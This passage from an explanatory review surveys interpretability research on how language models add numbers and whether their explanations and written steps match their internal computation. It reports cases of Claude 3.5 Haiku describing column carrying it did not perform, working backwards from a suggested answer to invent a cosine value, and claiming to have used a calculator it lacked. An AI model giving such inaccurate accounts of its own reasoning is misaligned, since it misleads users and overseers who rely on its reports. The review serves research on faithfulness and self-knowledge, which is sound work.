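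Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that carry out much of this computation. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of this type in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that match the different periods. The combined output of each group points to the right place on the circle, although no single neuron in the group gives the remainder.

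The researchers also moved activity between tasks. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer February to an unrelated question about months, and activity from a question about months made it complete an unrelated sum with 14, or sometimes 114. When Llama had given the wrong month, this method still recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. A wrong month therefore often doesn't mean the addition was wrong, since the model can make the mistake when it converts the sum to a month.

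Faults on different circles should produce different wrong answers. Imprecision on the large circles, for example, should leave the last digit correct. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that respond to odd and even sums, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers, such as from 14 to 13 and 15. The researchers could also change the answer by moving the activity to a new position on the circles, but only by making it about ten times its normal strength. Goodfire therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete.

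### Do these accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models don't use an algorithm, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they do. Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same network at different levels. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 4 looks like a memorised rule if you examine it alone. But it is part of a general method for finding the last digit if other neurons cover the remaining digits and their outputs combine to form a circle. The groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues found show how both descriptions can be true.

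The accounts do disagree on some points. Nikankin and colleagues argue that circles are only part of the mechanism, and a neuron for answers from 150 to 180 doesn't fit neatly into a set of repeating patterns. Kantamneni and Tegmark agree that their account fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than GPT-J and that Llama probably uses other methods too. The accounts also differ on where errors should occur. If a network adds by rotation, its error rate should change fairly smoothly with the size of the numbers and their position on each circle, whereas separately learned rules could fail on arbitrary pairs of numbers.

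The accounts agree on the main point of the comparison with a stated algorithm. For example, 47 + 38 and 41 + 44 both equal 85, but only the first needs a carry.

| Procedure | What goes wrong | Likely wrong answers to 47 + 38 | Does 41 + 44 avoid the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column algorithm | Lost carry | 75 | Yes |
| Many partial rules | Weak support for 85 | 75 or 95, which share many of its properties | Not in general |
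| Rotation | Imprecise large circles | 75 or 95 | No |
| Rotation | Fault on the odd–even circle | 84 or 86 | No |

If a model with either internal mechanism says that it added the units and carried the 1, it has described something else.

This conclusion covers only small numbers that each fit in one token. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time, or adds numbers that span several tokens, needs some way to combine the parts. It could use rotation within a token and carries between tokens. Researchers could read raw column sums and carries from Qwen3-4B's activity during ten-digit additions, so a network can contain these quantities too.

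Given the internal evidence, a model could fail the symbol test and still have a real procedure for addition. Adding by rotation is a general method, since it works for pairs of numbers the network has never seen together. But the network must have learned where each number belongs on the circles, and it has learned no place for a letter newly assigned to mean 6. The same procedure can work in a different notation when the model has learned what that notation stands for, as Llama has with the months of the year.

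A network can also learn a single exact procedure. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained 15 two-layer networks only on addition, using numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Before writing an answer, these networks identify the columns that sum to 9 and work out their carries from the right. Most of the networks got more than 99.999% of sums right. Quirke and colleagues looked for parts of a procedure they had already described, so they may have missed ways in which the networks differ. Still, this type of network can evidently learn more than partial rules. These networks received numbers as single digits and were trained on extra examples of rare chains of carries, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from whatever its training text contains.

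### Do carries make sums harder for models?

People are slower and make more mistakes when a sum needs a carry, which psychologists call the carry effect. In 2024, Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues asked more broadly whether language models share human learners' biases in problem solving. Pretrained models' errors suggest that a carry alone often makes little difference. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, for example, had trouble when the tens digits summed to 9, not with ordinary carries. GPT-J's answers that were 10 too low didn't depend on carries either.

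Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found a closer resemblance to people during training. A one-layer network trained on five-digit sums learned the digits that needed no carry before those that did. They compare this to the way people learn simple tasks before complex ones. But almost any learner should show this order, because a digit that receives a carry depends on more of the input. The result doesn't show that the network adds the way a child does, or that carries are difficult for a fully trained language model.

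### Choosing a procedure for each problem

A child who recalls 2 + 2 but counts on for 4 + 3 switches strategies. In Llama, by contrast, each problem activates the partial rules that match it, and the network adds up their effects. Different problems therefore involve different neurons, but the network combines their effects in the same way every time.

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, looked for a change of procedure in Gemma-2-2B. They gave it sums with every combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. For each combination, they ran the model on one sum, replaced one attention head's output with its output from another sum, and measured how far this moved the model towards the other sum's answer.

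The important heads fell into three broad patterns. One appeared when both numbers had the same length, and another when one of them had a single digit. The third appeared on the remaining sums, where the model seemed to combine heads from the other two patterns. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model changes its algorithm with the lengths of the numbers.

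Sun and colleagues' evidence is compatible with the model selecting between procedures but doesn't establish that it does. Gemma represents each digit as a separate token, so the digits to be added together are at different distances when the numbers differ in length. The model may need different attention heads to find those digits and still add them in the same way. Sun and colleagues didn't test the layers that process each token separately, where the other studies found most of the calculation, and they describe part of their evidence as preliminary.

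A stronger test would use sums of the same length, so that differences in reading the digits couldn't explain the result. If a model used only one of two procedures on each sum, switching off the neurons for either procedure should make its answers wrong only on the sums that used it. If it combined both on every sum, switching off either should lower accuracy somewhat on all of them. Nikankin and colleagues' result fell between these extremes. Switching off the neurons for a rule lowered accuracy more where the rule applied, but most of the answers there were still correct, which suggests that the model combined procedures more than it selected one.

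## When asked how it got an answer, does a model describe what it did?

Most researchers who found that language models add by combining partial rules or rotations studied models trained only to continue text, and didn't ask them how they added. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined both the calculation and the explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's assistant models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

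### Tracing the calculation

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that process each token separately. The second network has 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer. They discarded the weak contributions, grouped similar features by hand, and drew what remained as a diagram called an attribution graph.

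To learn what a feature does in addition, researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On a plot with one number along each axis, a feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of points.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel paths. One handles approximate size and includes a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates features for a sum near 92. The other handles last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

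The feature for the pair works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which the column algorithm also uses. But the model doesn't need to carry, because its estimate uses the approximate size of both full numbers, not just their tens digits.

An attribution graph describes the replacement network, so the researchers also had to change the features' activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path largely shut down, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active. The model answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the estimate and did not affect the last-digit path.

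The last-digit feature also works outside ordinary sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active when the model was about to write the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

These experiments are good evidence that the last-digit path controls the last digit. They are less informative about carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both produce a carry, so a network using the column algorithm would also change its answer from 95 to 98. A better test would insert the feature for 1 and 2, which produce no carry. The answer should then become 83 if the tens digit depends on a carry from the units, or 93 if the model combines the new last digit with an estimate near 92. For now, the best evidence against carrying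 is that the estimate hardly changed when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path.

### Why the explanation was different

The model might have used a different method in conversation than for a bare sum, so Lindsey and colleagues also traced how it produced the 95 there. They found the same features active.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating human-written explanations in its training text. It learned to do addition because training strengthened whatever internal activity led to correct answers. Because it learned these two skills separately, its explanation need not match its method. Anthropic adds that the model had to learn mental arithmetic without any hints about how to do it.

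This is plausible, but one conversation can't confirm it. The researchers traced how the model produced its answer, but not how it produced the explanation that followed. *What Would Falsify It?* points out that when an explanation leaves out a known cause, the model may or may not have used information about that cause while writing the explanation, and the text looks the same either way.

### How much does this case show?

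"How did you get that?" can also be a request for working that the listener can check. If the model interpreted the question that way, it answered well, because the method it gave is valid and leads to 95. The reply was still a false account of what the model had done, but this would be a failure of communication, and the model might have described its estimate if asked differently. Children who describe the standard calculation after using a shortcut may also be interpreting the question this way. Researchers could test this by saying that they want the actual process, even if it isn't a proper method, or by offering several descriptions to choose from, including false ones such as counting on.

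The case also covers only one model and one kind of problem. In other models, Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for different digit positions, which differs from combining an estimate with a last digit. The neurons for addition and subtraction also differed. Among the 100 most important neurons for each digit position, the two operations shared about 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. An accurate description of how one model adds may therefore be wrong for another model, or for the same model when it subtracts.

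A more technical objection is that the traced circuit is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of the mechanism. The untraced part could include a path that carries digits.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that no addition circuit found in a language model so far lets researchers change a digit and get the correct resulting carry. In its own experiments on Olmo 3 7B, probes could read carries from the network's activity while the model was adding with written steps. But swapping activity between problems with opposite carries produced the expected answer in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs with one method, and never with another. So researchers can find information about carries in a network without knowing how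 the network uses it.

Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku does have a hidden path that carries the 1, its explanation would still be incomplete because it omits the estimate, which affected the answer. Barez and colleagues argue that we should expect such omissions because a single sequential account can capture at most one of many pathways running at once. That seems too pessimistic for a sum this small, since "I estimated about 92 and knew it ended in 5" describes both paths.

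### What wrong answers would add

The correct answer, 95, fits both the model's explanation and the traced circuit. An answer of 85 would also fit both, since either an omitted carry or a low estimate could produce it. An answer of 105 would be more useful for telling them apart, because a high estimate could produce it but an omitted carry couldn't.

With more errors, you could also check whether they all occur in the 45% or so of sums that need a carry. If carries make no difference, the chance that ten errors all occur in those sums is $0.45^{10}$, or about 1 in 3,000. A few dozen errors could be enough to contradict a stated procedure that includes carrying.

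A model's explanation of a wrong answer is harder to interpret. If you ask how it got 85, it can read the 85 in the conversation and work out that forgetting the carry would produce it. That explanation would fit even if the error came from a bad estimate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets conditions for a genuine report that would exclude such an explanation. The description must be accurate, it must change if the internal state changes, and the model must not have inferred it just by reading its own output.

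A simple control would be to replace the model's 95 with 85 in the transcript and then ask how it got that answer. If the model explains the planted 85 as readily as its own errors, its explanations reveal little about what caused the errors.

No published study seems to have compared a large set of a model's wrong answers with its explanations of those answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J's errors were related to carrying, but GPT-J isn't an assistant model, and they didn't ask it to explain the errors. Assistant models can explain their answers but are likely to make few mistakes on two-digit sums. They would make more on longer numbers, but they might use a different procedure for those.

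### Tasks with no familiar explanation

A model would probably describe the column algorithm whether or not it added that way, because so much text about addition describes it. The description would therefore be weak evidence of how the model adds, even if it were accurate. Ryd (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, tried to avoid this problem by teaching models some tasks whose rules they couldn't recall from existing text.

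Ryd trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer without written steps. In the task closest to arithmetic, one table assigned numbers to Greek letters and another assigned colours to numbers. Given two letters, the model had to name the colour assigned to the difference between their numbers, so if the letters stood for 9 and 4, the right answer was the colour for 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed every time, so the model couldn't memorise the answers. A model that solved new examples almost certainly worked out the difference in some form, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

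The other tasks were chess puzzles, a made-up game on a 4 × 4 board, and sorting four to eight numbers. After each answer, Ryd asked the model to justify it. For every task except chess, Ryd also asked the model in a separate conversation to state the rules. Another language model, which knew the rules, graded the replies.

Training improved accuracy on all four tasks, but the explanations for chess and the board game didn't improve. The models often made up rules. Sorting was the only task they could explain, and even there they sometimes said they had put the numbers in alphabetical order.

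In a variation on the table task, the hidden step was addition instead of subtraction, and the trained models often stated the right rule. But Ryd found that they had guessed it about as often before any training, so correct explanations need to be compared with a baseline. That baseline is missing when a model says that it adds by columns.

Some of these failures may have come from the training. After long training on chess, the models tended to answer any question about chess with a move. They also learned the tasks narrowly, and did noticeably worse when they had to insert a number into a sorted list. Models that were allowed to reason in words while learning the board game learned to play it but still couldn't state the rules, and gpt-oss-20b continued to say that it didn't know them.

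### Knowing a method without using it

A model can also describe a procedure correctly but fail to carry it out. In an example from Zhang's *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and that 9.11 − 9.9 was 0.21, when it is −0.79. Yet when asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and used the same two numbers in a correctly worked example.

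The model's reason for its wrong answer was that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place. That would make 9.9 the larger number, so the stated reason can't account for the answer. The 0.21 looks like a column error. Someone with the Borrow-No-Decrement bug would borrow to get 11 − 9 = 2 in the tenths, forget to reduce the 9 in the units, and get 0.21. One answer isn't enough to diagnose a bug, but it can suggest a procedure that the explanation doesn't mention.

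Zhang argues that explaining and calculating are separate abilities because a model learns both by predicting text, and training never requires it to use one for the other. To test this, Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as an instruction, as an equation and as a sentence about an everyday situation. In Llama 2 7B's internal activity, the instructions clustered well away from the equations and the everyday sentences.

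This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. An instruction such as "first break one number into parts" has different words from an equation, so you would expect different activity even if the model used the same knowledge for both. The test also compares finished pieces of text and doesn't change anything inside the network to see whether one ability depends on the other.

Zhang goes further and argues that the design of these networks prevents them from calculating exactly. The argument rests partly on the mistaken claim that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve and that includes multiplying two whole numbers. The small network that Bai and colleagues trained also got every four-digit product in its test right without written steps, although it had learned only multiplication. Zhang's examples do show a gap between explaining and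 calculating, but that gap isn't necessarily permanent.

### Training models to report what they do

If models explain themselves badly because training never rewarded accurate reports, further training might improve their explanations, but researchers would need to know which reports are accurate. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that the researchers had chosen at random.

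Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary customers. One customer, for example, might choose between flats by giving a fixed weight to each of five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The researchers then used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

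The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the models' reports were almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense can't explain the result. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the customers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

Accuracy also improved for choices the models hadn't been trained on, where they relied on their own assumptions, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Learning a preference may also teach a model to describe that preference, even if the description doesn't draw on the process that makes the choice.

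In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for that connection by training Qwen3 models on similar choices but never on reports. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make the choices well before it could describe how it made them.

| Training step | Match between choices and intended preferences | Match between reports and choices |
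|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but didn't develop accurate reports. In the large model, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by step 3,000. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the network can only report information that is available early enough for the layers that put it into words to use. Their explanation is supported by a 14-billion-parameter model, which reported its preferences better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

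They also compared which trained parts of the network mattered for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical, was 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports depend partly on the same internal information as the choices. The same obstacle may apply to arithmetic, since models often do much of the calculation in their middle and later layers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

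Preferences are simpler to report than a calculation with several steps. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to mechanism. They changed part of Qwen3-8B's internal activity or removed a hint from its prompt, recorded how its answer changed, and trained a copy of the model to predict these results. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the recorded result exactly.

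| Model making the prediction | Changes to internal activity | Removal of a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, because Qwen3-8B learned to predict its own behaviour better than Llama learned to predict it. But Llama still scored 54.1%, so much of the improvement doesn't require such access. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B was also describing the original model, and training may have changed how the copy itself worked.

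*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on explanations constructed to fit the models' own answers in classification tasks. Faithfulness scores for 13-billion-parameter models rose by 0.115, 0.094 and 0.292 for three styles of explanation. Training on the correct answers alone often raised the scores by less than 0.01 or lowered them, so the improvement didn't come simply from getting better at the tasks.

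None of these studies trained a model to explain its arithmetic. Researchers could adapt Li and colleagues' method by asking a model what it would answer to 36 + 59 if the features for 6 and 9 were replaced with those for 1 and 2, and then making the replacement to check. A correct prediction of 93 would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than a description of carrying, because the model couldn't get the prediction from a textbook.

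## When a model writes out the steps first, does it carry them out?

The steps a model writes before its answer can be part of the calculation, unlike the explanation Claude 3.5 Haiku gave after adding 36 and 59. But a model may also write steps that don't affect its answer. Researchers have tested for this by changing the steps and by looking inside models as the models write.

Even when a model uses every step it writes, the steps don't show how it does each addition. In the line "7 + 5 + carry 0 = 12; write 2 and carry 1", the model produces the 12 without any written working. It may use a stored fact for 7 + 5, add by rotation or combine many partial rules. The line 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 contains two additions but shows only one result, so you can't tell from it whether the network formed 14 before 15. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* looks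 for this intermediate sum by comparing how probable 14 and 15 are in the network's activity just before it writes the result.

A chain of thought can therefore be faithful about the columns and carries without showing how the model adds two digits. Similarly, a child's written work doesn't show whether the child recalled 7 + 5 or counted up from 7.

### Removing a carry

Suppose a model is adding 4570 and 3450 and has written out the units and tens columns. You change the end of the tens line from "carry 1" to "carry 0", delete anything after it, and let the model continue. If the model relies on the written carry, it will get 9 in the hundreds and 7 in the thousands, and answer 7920. If it works out the sum separately, it will answer 8020. An answer of 8920 would suggest that it used the written carry for the hundreds digit but not the thousands digit.

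The later lines have to be deleted. If the hundreds line still ends with "write 0 and carry 1", a model that just copies the written digits into its answer will give 8020, even though its answer depends entirely on the written steps.

An answer of 8020 is also ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the altered line. That line contradicts itself, since a total of 12 should produce a carry. The model might write that the carry should be 1, or continue with "5 + 4 + carry 1" without comment. The answer clearly departs from the written steps only if the model writes columns that lead to 7920 and then answers 8020.

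You can avoid the contradiction by comparing two correct problems, such as 4570 + 3450 and 4520 + 3450. The hundreds digits are the same in both, but only the first has a carry into the hundreds. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* built four-digit problems this way for its experiments on internal activity, and in some of them the text ended by stating the incoming carry.

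Interrupting a model may cause mistakes even if the steps are right, so the test needs a control. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes a suitable one, in which another model rewords the steps without changing their content.

### Models that follow or ignore a changed step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a test of this kind on other problems. They took solutions with several written steps and a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted the model as following the error if its final answer was wrong. The table shows how often this happened when they changed a number or an operation.

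| Model | School word problems | Harder multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 12% | about 78% |

The size of the change made little difference. Adding 1 to a number misled the models about as often as more than doubling it.

The interruption may have caused some of the wrong answers to the harder problems. But when Jia and Mu inserted misleading remarks in words instead of changing numbers, Gemma got only 18.6% of these problems wrong, so interruption alone can't explain most of the 64.5%.

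Jia and Mu conclude that written steps affect a model's answer on hard problems but not on easy ones. The conclusion about easy problems seems too strong, because a model that rejects a wrong step might still have used the right one. Similarly, a person who finds 7 × 2 = 19 in their notes will probably work it out again, but may still use the notes when they are correct.

It's also unclear how often the models noticed the error. Jia and Mu had another language model judge whether each recovery was silent or openly corrected the error. It called 4% to 89% of recoveries silent, depending on its instructions. The rates in the table don't depend on this judgement.

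If column addition follows the same pattern, a model that can easily add four-digit numbers without writing out the steps should usually answer 8020 after you remove the carry. It should be more likely to follow a false carry in a sum too long for it to add that way.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why models miss errors in written arithmetic. Four small models had to judge solutions containing mistakes such as 5 + 8 = 16, and they relied heavily on attention heads that check whether the numbers in a solution match one another. If a solution says 5 + 8 = 13 and then that Jane has 16 apples, the numbers don't match. If it has 16 in both places, they match, so this check misses the error.

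The models could have found the error by adding 5 and 8 themselves, but they did most of their arithmetic in later layers than their checking. When Bertolazzi and colleagues fed activity from the later layers back into earlier ones, the models became much better at detecting errors. This suggests that a false carry is more likely to go undetected if the following lines are consistent with it.

Wu and colleagues trained models on written multiplications into which they had put errors, including false carries where a column came to 9 or 10, but this did not teach the models to correct themselves.

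### Wrong steps and right answers in reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length seem to recover from a changed step more often. Jia and Mu also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. On a varied set of hard tasks, a changed step led it to a wrong answer in 16.8% of cases, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama. They attribute the lower rate to training that encourages checking.

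The comparison isn't exact, because the reasoning model's shorter solutions were left out. The changed steps were also in the solution that model writes after its long initial reasoning. If that reasoning was still in its context, the model could have taken the correct values from there.

*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) describes models' different reactions to the same kind of error. One problem required subtracting $7 from $40, and the altered solution gave $89 instead of $33. Some models called this a typo and recalculated, while others continued from the wrong number. Another response said it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, but then worked around the error without identifying it.

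The same study removed steps from solutions. With or without those steps, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 99% of the answers right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 98%. These models evidently didn't need every step on those problems, though they may have filled in the missing steps as they continued.

Some researchers doubt that the content of the steps matters much. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Weiyan Shi and co-authors found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models had little effect on their answers to maths questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall.

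Neither result shows that a model would ignore a carry in a long addition. Reasoning text often includes repetition, checks and abandoned attempts, which you can delete without losing anything the answer needs. The column algorithm has no such spare steps, because each carry can change the next digit.

The test is difficult to run on the newest closed models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, as Quanta Magazine notes, so outside researchers can't simply find a carry in it and change it. Several of the researchers interviewed also accepted that failures in smaller open models may not occur in these systems.

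### When the network works out each value

Researchers can also test whether a model carries out its steps by looking for the results inside the network before the model writes them. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three solved examples, the models copied the equations, wrote B = 5, substituted it to get A = 1 + 5, and ended with A = 6. All the values were single digits, and the models got nearly every problem right.

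The researchers trained linear probes to read the values of A and B from the network's activity at each token and layer. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, an earlier preprint by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), used the same kind of problem but got a different result. The table shows the probes' best accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Value | Preprint, before the chain | 2026 paper, before the chain | 2026 paper, during the chain |
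|---|---|---|---|
| B, which needs one calculation | 99.7% | 50.5% | 100% |
| A, which needs two | 54.7% | 17.9% | at least 97% |

Kudo and colleagues concluded in the preprint that models solve one-step problems before they start writing, but in the 2026 paper they concluded that models work out even the values for these problems while writing out the steps. The other eight models in that paper followed the same pattern. For each value, the probes' accuracy rose a few tokens before the model wrote it.

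The preprint's probes may have learned some of the arithmetic themselves. There are only 110 ways to add or subtract two digits and get a result from 0 to 9, so 10,000 training problems would include all of them many times. A probe could learn that 2 + 3 goes with 5 even if the network hadn't yet added the numbers. The 2026 paper tested its probes on calculations that weren't in their training problems. The preprint doesn't mention this precaution, which probably explains much of the difference.

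Kudo and colleagues then replaced parts of Qwen2.5-7B's activity with activity from another problem. Doing this within the chain often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, but doing it in the original question had little effect. The most recent mention of a value mattered most, so the 5 in A = 1 + 5 depended on the earlier line B = 5. In some other model families, the question had a weak effect on the intermediate results.

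In another test from the preprint, the researchers made the network's activity conflict with the written chain. The question contained B = 2 + 4, but they replaced the network's activity there with activity from B = 2 + 3, then forced the model to write a chain based on 2 + 4. In all 2,000 trials, the answer agreed with the chain. When the model wrote its own chain, the same replacement changed the answer every time, presumably because the model copied 2 + 3 into the chain.

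This is good evidence that the model used what it had written. But the test was easier than removing a carry, which makes the written step contradict the digits in the question, because here the words of the question still agreed with the chain. That may be why Gemma ignored most changed steps in word problems while Qwen always followed its chain.

These results are evidence that the chain is faithful in the sense that the answer depends on it. They don't show how the model got from 2 + 3 to 5, since it still did that calculation without writing out any steps. Kudo and colleagues also didn't study what led the model to write those particular steps.

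### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A model's answer can depend on its steps even if the model chose the steps to reach that answer. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and said that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.

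The researchers' attribution graph showed that the model got 0.8 by combining the suggested 4 with the upcoming multiplication by 5, in effect dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that answer instead.

By contrast, when the same model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working out the square root of 64, and its result was correct whatever answer the researchers suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the method could have missed one.

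Changing a step wouldn't reveal this kind of unfaithfulness. If you replaced 0.8 with 0.6, the model might well multiply by 5 and answer 3. This would show that the answer depended on the written value, but not that the original value had come from the suggested answer. The example is compatible with Kudo and colleagues' findings, because they tested whether the chain affects the answer, not what determines the chain.

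You could test whether a model works backwards in addition by telling it that someone got 7920 for 4570 + 3450. If the model adds the columns, it should still carry from the tens. If it works backwards from 7920, its written steps should omit that carry. The square root example suggests that working backwards is more likely with sums that are hard for the model.

When models work backwards from an answer, their steps don't always justify it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models had to write reasoning that a student might have used to reach a given wrong answer. They often solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step. One got 18 and then changed the calculation to reach 36. Another got 10 and then subtracted something for no reason to reach 4. The task required a wrong answer, so these examples don't show how often models do this when asked for the correct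 one.

A model's final answer can also have no visible connection to the steps it wrote. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a small Qwen2.5 model that wrote a long solution to a competition problem and then apparently guessed the answer, 80, which didn't follow from the solution.

### Noisy steps and likely answers

Mistakes in the steps can show how a model carries them out. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), an early example, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy studied shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To decode a word with a shift of 3, you move each letter back three places, so FDW becomes CAT. They had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time, writing each result before giving the whole word.

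GPT-4 got almost nothing right at most letter shifts when it didn't write out the steps, and averaged 32% when it did. It was nearly perfect when numbers replaced the letters, so it could follow steps of this form, and its difficulty was in shifting the letters.

Accuracy fell as the shift increased to 12, but was high again near 25. This makes sense if GPT-4 could also move letters forward, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. Its wrong letters support this explanation. With a shift of 21, F should become K, which is 21 places back or five places forward. GPT-4 sometimes moved five places back instead, which gives A. This error resembles a bug in a child's arithmetic procedure, and it reveals a choice of direction that the written line, F → A, doesn't show.

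GPT-4's final word didn't always match the letters it had written. The table separates common words (such as "mariner") from nonsense (such as "xcbrouw"), with 100 examples in each row.

| Shift | Correct answer | Wrong letters followed by the right answer | Right letters followed by a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Common word | 34 of 74 | 7 of 26 |
| 4 | Nonsense | 1 of 79 | 14 of 21 |
| 13 | Common word | 55 of 84 | 1 of 16 |
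| 13 | Nonsense | 19 of 84 | 9 of 16 |

GPT-4 evidently favoured answers that looked like real words. If the letters in its steps spelled STAZ, it might answer STAY, which could correct a mistake or introduce one. With a shift of 13, it got 70% of common words right and 26% of nonsense words. It also often corrected mistakes at that shift, which suggests memorisation too, because people often use a shift of 13 online to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers.

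Even so, GPT-4 needed the content of the steps. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, it did about as badly as it did without steps. Some models can use meaningless symbols, but they seem to need special training to do so.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. A preference for likely answers should have less effect on addition, because no answer to a sum of random numbers looks much more likely than the others before you do the calculation.

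### Errors inside a written line

The written line 327 + 471 = 798 is a short arithmetic problem. If a model solves it the same way it solves a bare sum, its internal activity should show similar signs of error in both cases. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*.

They first trained probes on the model's activity at the equals sign of bare three-digit sums, just before it wrote its answer. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the correct first digit. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers, even though many of the model's answers in the set were wrong. The activity therefore often contained information about the correct digit even when the model was about to write a different one.

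The probes may have done some of the addition themselves, but the network seems to have done at least part of it. Other probes could decode most digits of the two numbers at layer 5, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, while the correct answer could be decoded only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer.

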